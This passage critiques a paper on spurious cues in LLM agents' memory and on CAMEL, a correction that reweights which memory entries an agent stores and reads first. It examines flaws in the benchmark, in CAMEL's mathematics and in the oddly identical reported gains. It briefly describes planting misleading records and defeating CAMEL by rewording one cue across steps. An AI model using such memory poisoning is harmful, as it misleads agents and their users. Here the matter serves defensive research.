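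A pair enters the benchmark only if its association disappears after conditioning on the confounder and a test on edited runs gives a consistent result. The conditioning check makes sense for observed confounders. But as described, it can't validate the hidden-confounder and collider pairs, which make up two thirds of the benchmark. Nobody can condition on a hidden cause, and conditioning on a collider normally creates an association instead of removing one.

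For the second check, the researchers hold the suspected confounder fixed in one set of runs and let it vary in another. If the pair is spurious, the association should appear only where the confounder varies. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, they replay the runs in the simulator. In LoCoMo and WebShop, one language model rewrites the text and another checks it for inconsistencies. Rewriting a conversation doesn't show what would have happened, because no person or environment responds to the change. More than half of the pairs (12,353) come from LoCoMo and WebShop.

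The paper's examples of this check are hard to interpret. The examples for hidden confounders all share the flaw in the spiral example, since each holds fixed the feature whose link with success it reports. The paper treats two different results as confirmation: it reports that the pattern survived in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and LoCoMo, but that "premium" product descriptions had no correlation with successful purchases in WebShop.

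The collider examples have a different problem. In ALFWorld, the supposed collider is a short run, because a lucky pickup location and efficient cooling both save steps. The paper reports that the link between pickup location and success vanishes when the step count is held fixed, but comparing runs of equal length should normally create such a link. The link would vanish if the researchers could set a run's length independently of what the agent does, but the agent's actions determine the length. The paper also checks that the link disappears once the excluded runs are restored, which is the right test for a collider.

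Even that test works only if some runs pass the filter, and neither example filter would have selected any of the runs described. The first example defines a short run as fewer than eight steps, but the paper gives a range of 9 to 49 steps for ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, the filter keeps experiments with fewer than ten steps, while the reference runs have at least 15.

The observed-confounder pairs from the two simulators have the best support, but there are only 3,239 of them, about 15% of the total. Even these are open to question because they come from expert runs, which normally succeed. A feature can correlate with success only if some runs fail, and the paper doesn't report how many failed.

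These problems mainly weaken the comparisons between types of cue, including the claim that hidden confounders are the hardest. They also make the total of 21,972 an unreliable count of the spurious associations in the records. They matter less for the finding that planted records mislead agents, which doesn't depend on why the feature and the outcome were associated. But since the researchers planted the records, the results can't show how often an agent's own memory would mislead it in this way.

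### How CAMEL works

The same paper proposes a correction called CAMEL. It leaves the text of each entry alone and changes which entries the agent stores, the vectors used to search them, and the order in which the agent reads the results:

- **Subtract what a step has in common.** Entries written in the same step share a context, such as the room or the task type. CAMEL subtracts the mean μ of their vectors from each vector h, which gives h̃ = h − μ.
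- **Store by novelty.** An agent that stores only successful runs conditions on the outcome, which can create collider bias. CAMEL instead stores an entry unless its vector points in exactly the same direction as one already in memory.
- **Rerank by stability.** CAMEL looks for directions v₁, …, v_L along which entries differ more between steps than within them, and treats these directions as non-causal. It gives each retrieved entry m the score σ(m) = median of |v_ℓ · h̃_m| and puts the entries with the lowest scores first.

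A two-dimensional example shows the intended effect. Let the first number in each vector measure how much a note is about cooling, and the second how strongly it reflects kitchen 10. The agent has to cool a tomato in kitchen 10, so its query is (1, 1). The memory system scores each note by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers in the query and adding the results. The memory holds four notes from two steps, each taken in a different kitchen.

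| Note | Original vector | Match | After subtracting the step mean | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, kitchen 10 | (2, 3) | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Washing, kitchen 10 | (0, 3) | 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Cooling, kitchen 4 | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Washing, kitchen 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 |

Before the correction, the washing note from kitchen 10 ranks above the cooling note from kitchen 4 only because it comes from the right kitchen. Subtracting the means, (1, 3) and (1, 0), removes the kitchen's influence, so both cooling notes then rank above both washing notes.

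#### The first entry in each step

CAMEL stores entries before a step finishes. It subtracts the mean of the entries written so far, so it stores the first entry unchanged, and it never revises that entry later. If the agent writes the washing notes first, the one from kitchen 10 stays at (0, 3), with a match of 3, while the cooling note from the same kitchen becomes (2, 0), with a match of 2. The washing note now ranks first, although it ranked second before the correction.

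Reranking can repair this if it correctly identifies the second number as the non-causal direction. The washing note from kitchen 10 then has a σ of 3 and moves to the end. But the other three notes, including the irrelevant washing note from kitchen 4, tie at a σ of 0 because the new order ignores how well a note matches the query. Reranking also does not remove any notes, so the model still reads the misleading one, only later.

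The subtraction does nothing if a step has only one entry, which may be common. The paper says that a step in the benchmark ends whenever the agent reads from or writes to memory, so no step could contain two entries, but its account of CAMEL allows several per step. Reranking would also fail if every step had one entry, because there would be no variation within steps to compare with the variation between them. An attacker can exploit this weakness by rewording a misleading cue several times and planting one version in each step, as in one of the paper's own attacks on CAMEL.

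The median also causes a problem when there are three or more non-causal directions. An entry with values of 3, 0 and 0 along them has a median of 0, so CAMEL treats it as perfectly stable even though it depends strongly on one of them. The paper's proof that σ is 0 only for entries with no non-causal component is therefore wrong in these cases.

#### When the shared content matters

CAMEL treats whatever the entries in a step have in common as irrelevant context, even when it is something the agent may need to know. If both notes from kitchen 10 were about cooling and had the vector (2, 3), subtracting their mean would leave (0, 0), which matches no query. If an agent wrote several notes in one step about a broken fridge, CAMEL would weaken the part of their vectors that represents the fridge being broken. The paper's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the average content is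 the same in every step.

A confounder such as task type is harder to handle because it is also a real cause of success. An agent that has to cool a tomato should look for records of cooling tasks. The adjustment formula keeps task type and uses it to compare runs of the same type. CAMEL is designed to remove task type from the vectors, which could make useful records harder to find.

### The reported improvements

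The table shows the published results for Llama-4 on household tasks, before and after applying CAMEL.

| Memory | Accuracy | Observed confounder | Hidden confounder | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 58.4% → 66.0% | 31.7% → 12.7% | 48.3% → 29.0% | 24.9% → 6.5% |
| Mem0 | 59.8% → 67.4% | 36.4% → 17.4% | 53.9% → 34.6% | 29.7% → 11.3% |
| G-Memory | 83.4% → 91.0% | 41.9% → 22.9% | 57.6% → 38.3% | 34.2% → 15.8% |
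| AriGraph | 71.6% → 83.2% | 46.2% → 27.2% | 61.8% → 42.5% | 38.7% → 20.3% |

With G-Memory, for example, errors from observed confounders fell from 41.9% to 22.9%, while accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. These appear to be large improvements.

However, the changes are almost identical in every row. Errors from observed confounders fall by exactly 19.0 points in all four memory systems, those from hidden confounders by 19.3 and those from colliders by 18.4. Accuracy rises by 7.6 points in three of the four. The pattern continues across all 48 combinations of model, memory system and environment:

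| Measure | Change | Combinations with exactly this change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +7.6 points | 43 of 48 |
| Observed confounder | −19.0 points | 44 of 48 |
| Hidden confounder | −19.3 points | 48 of 48 |
| Collider | −18.4 points | 47 of 48 |

Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree this closely. Each figure is an average of six runs, and for Llama-4 with CAMEL, the standard deviations of the hidden-confounder results range from 0.5 to 8.9 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of six runs would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the changes should differ noticeably between combinations. The paper also gives two different standard deviations for A-Mem's 66.0% accuracy, 7.1 points in one table and 1.3 in another.

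The paper doesn't mention the repeated differences. A mistake in preparing the tables could explain them, but whatever the reason, the results with CAMEL can't be independent measurements, so they aren't evidence that CAMEL works. They are also a reason to treat the paper's other figures with caution until someone repeats the experiments.

### What an agent should store

CAMEL's novelty rule rejects only exact duplicates, so an agent that follows it stores nearly everything, including its mistakes. Xiong and colleagues measured how much this harmed the performance of three agents: one that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's route and one that classified network attacks.

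| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed starting examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every run did worse than agents that stored nothing new, and agents that stored only runs checked against the correct answer did best. A deployed agent rarely has the correct answer to check against. Storing only the runs that a language model approves is more realistic, but the driving agent still did worse this way than with its starting memory alone.

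These results concern a different use of memory, so they don't contradict the advice against choosing which records to store by outcome. An agent that copies its records does better with good examples, but one that compares its records to learn which habits work also needs the failures, because a memory of only successes can't show how often the same habits failed.

An agent can keep every run with its outcome and choose among them later. Wang and colleagues' method, Anti-Persistence, does this, retrieving successful runs when the agent needs an example or a plan and failed runs when it needs a warning. Averaged over three models and three environments, it succeeded in 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that retrieved stored runs directly and 49.0% for one that stored rules. But it can still spread a spurious habit. If most successful runs start with the agent going to the fridge,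 an agent that retrieves only successes will usually see that first move, whether or not it helped.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* suggests that agents label each record with the earlier event that caused it, so that later searches can use causes as well as similarity. But the agent would have to guess these causes from the same confounded records, and a wrong guess would stay in memory like any other entry.

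An agent could get better evidence by occasionally ignoring its memory. Suppose the household agent chose its first move by coin flip in a random 10% of its runs and marked those runs in its memory. After 2,000 runs, it would have about 100 randomised runs with each first move, enough to tell that its first move had not caused the original 35-point gap.
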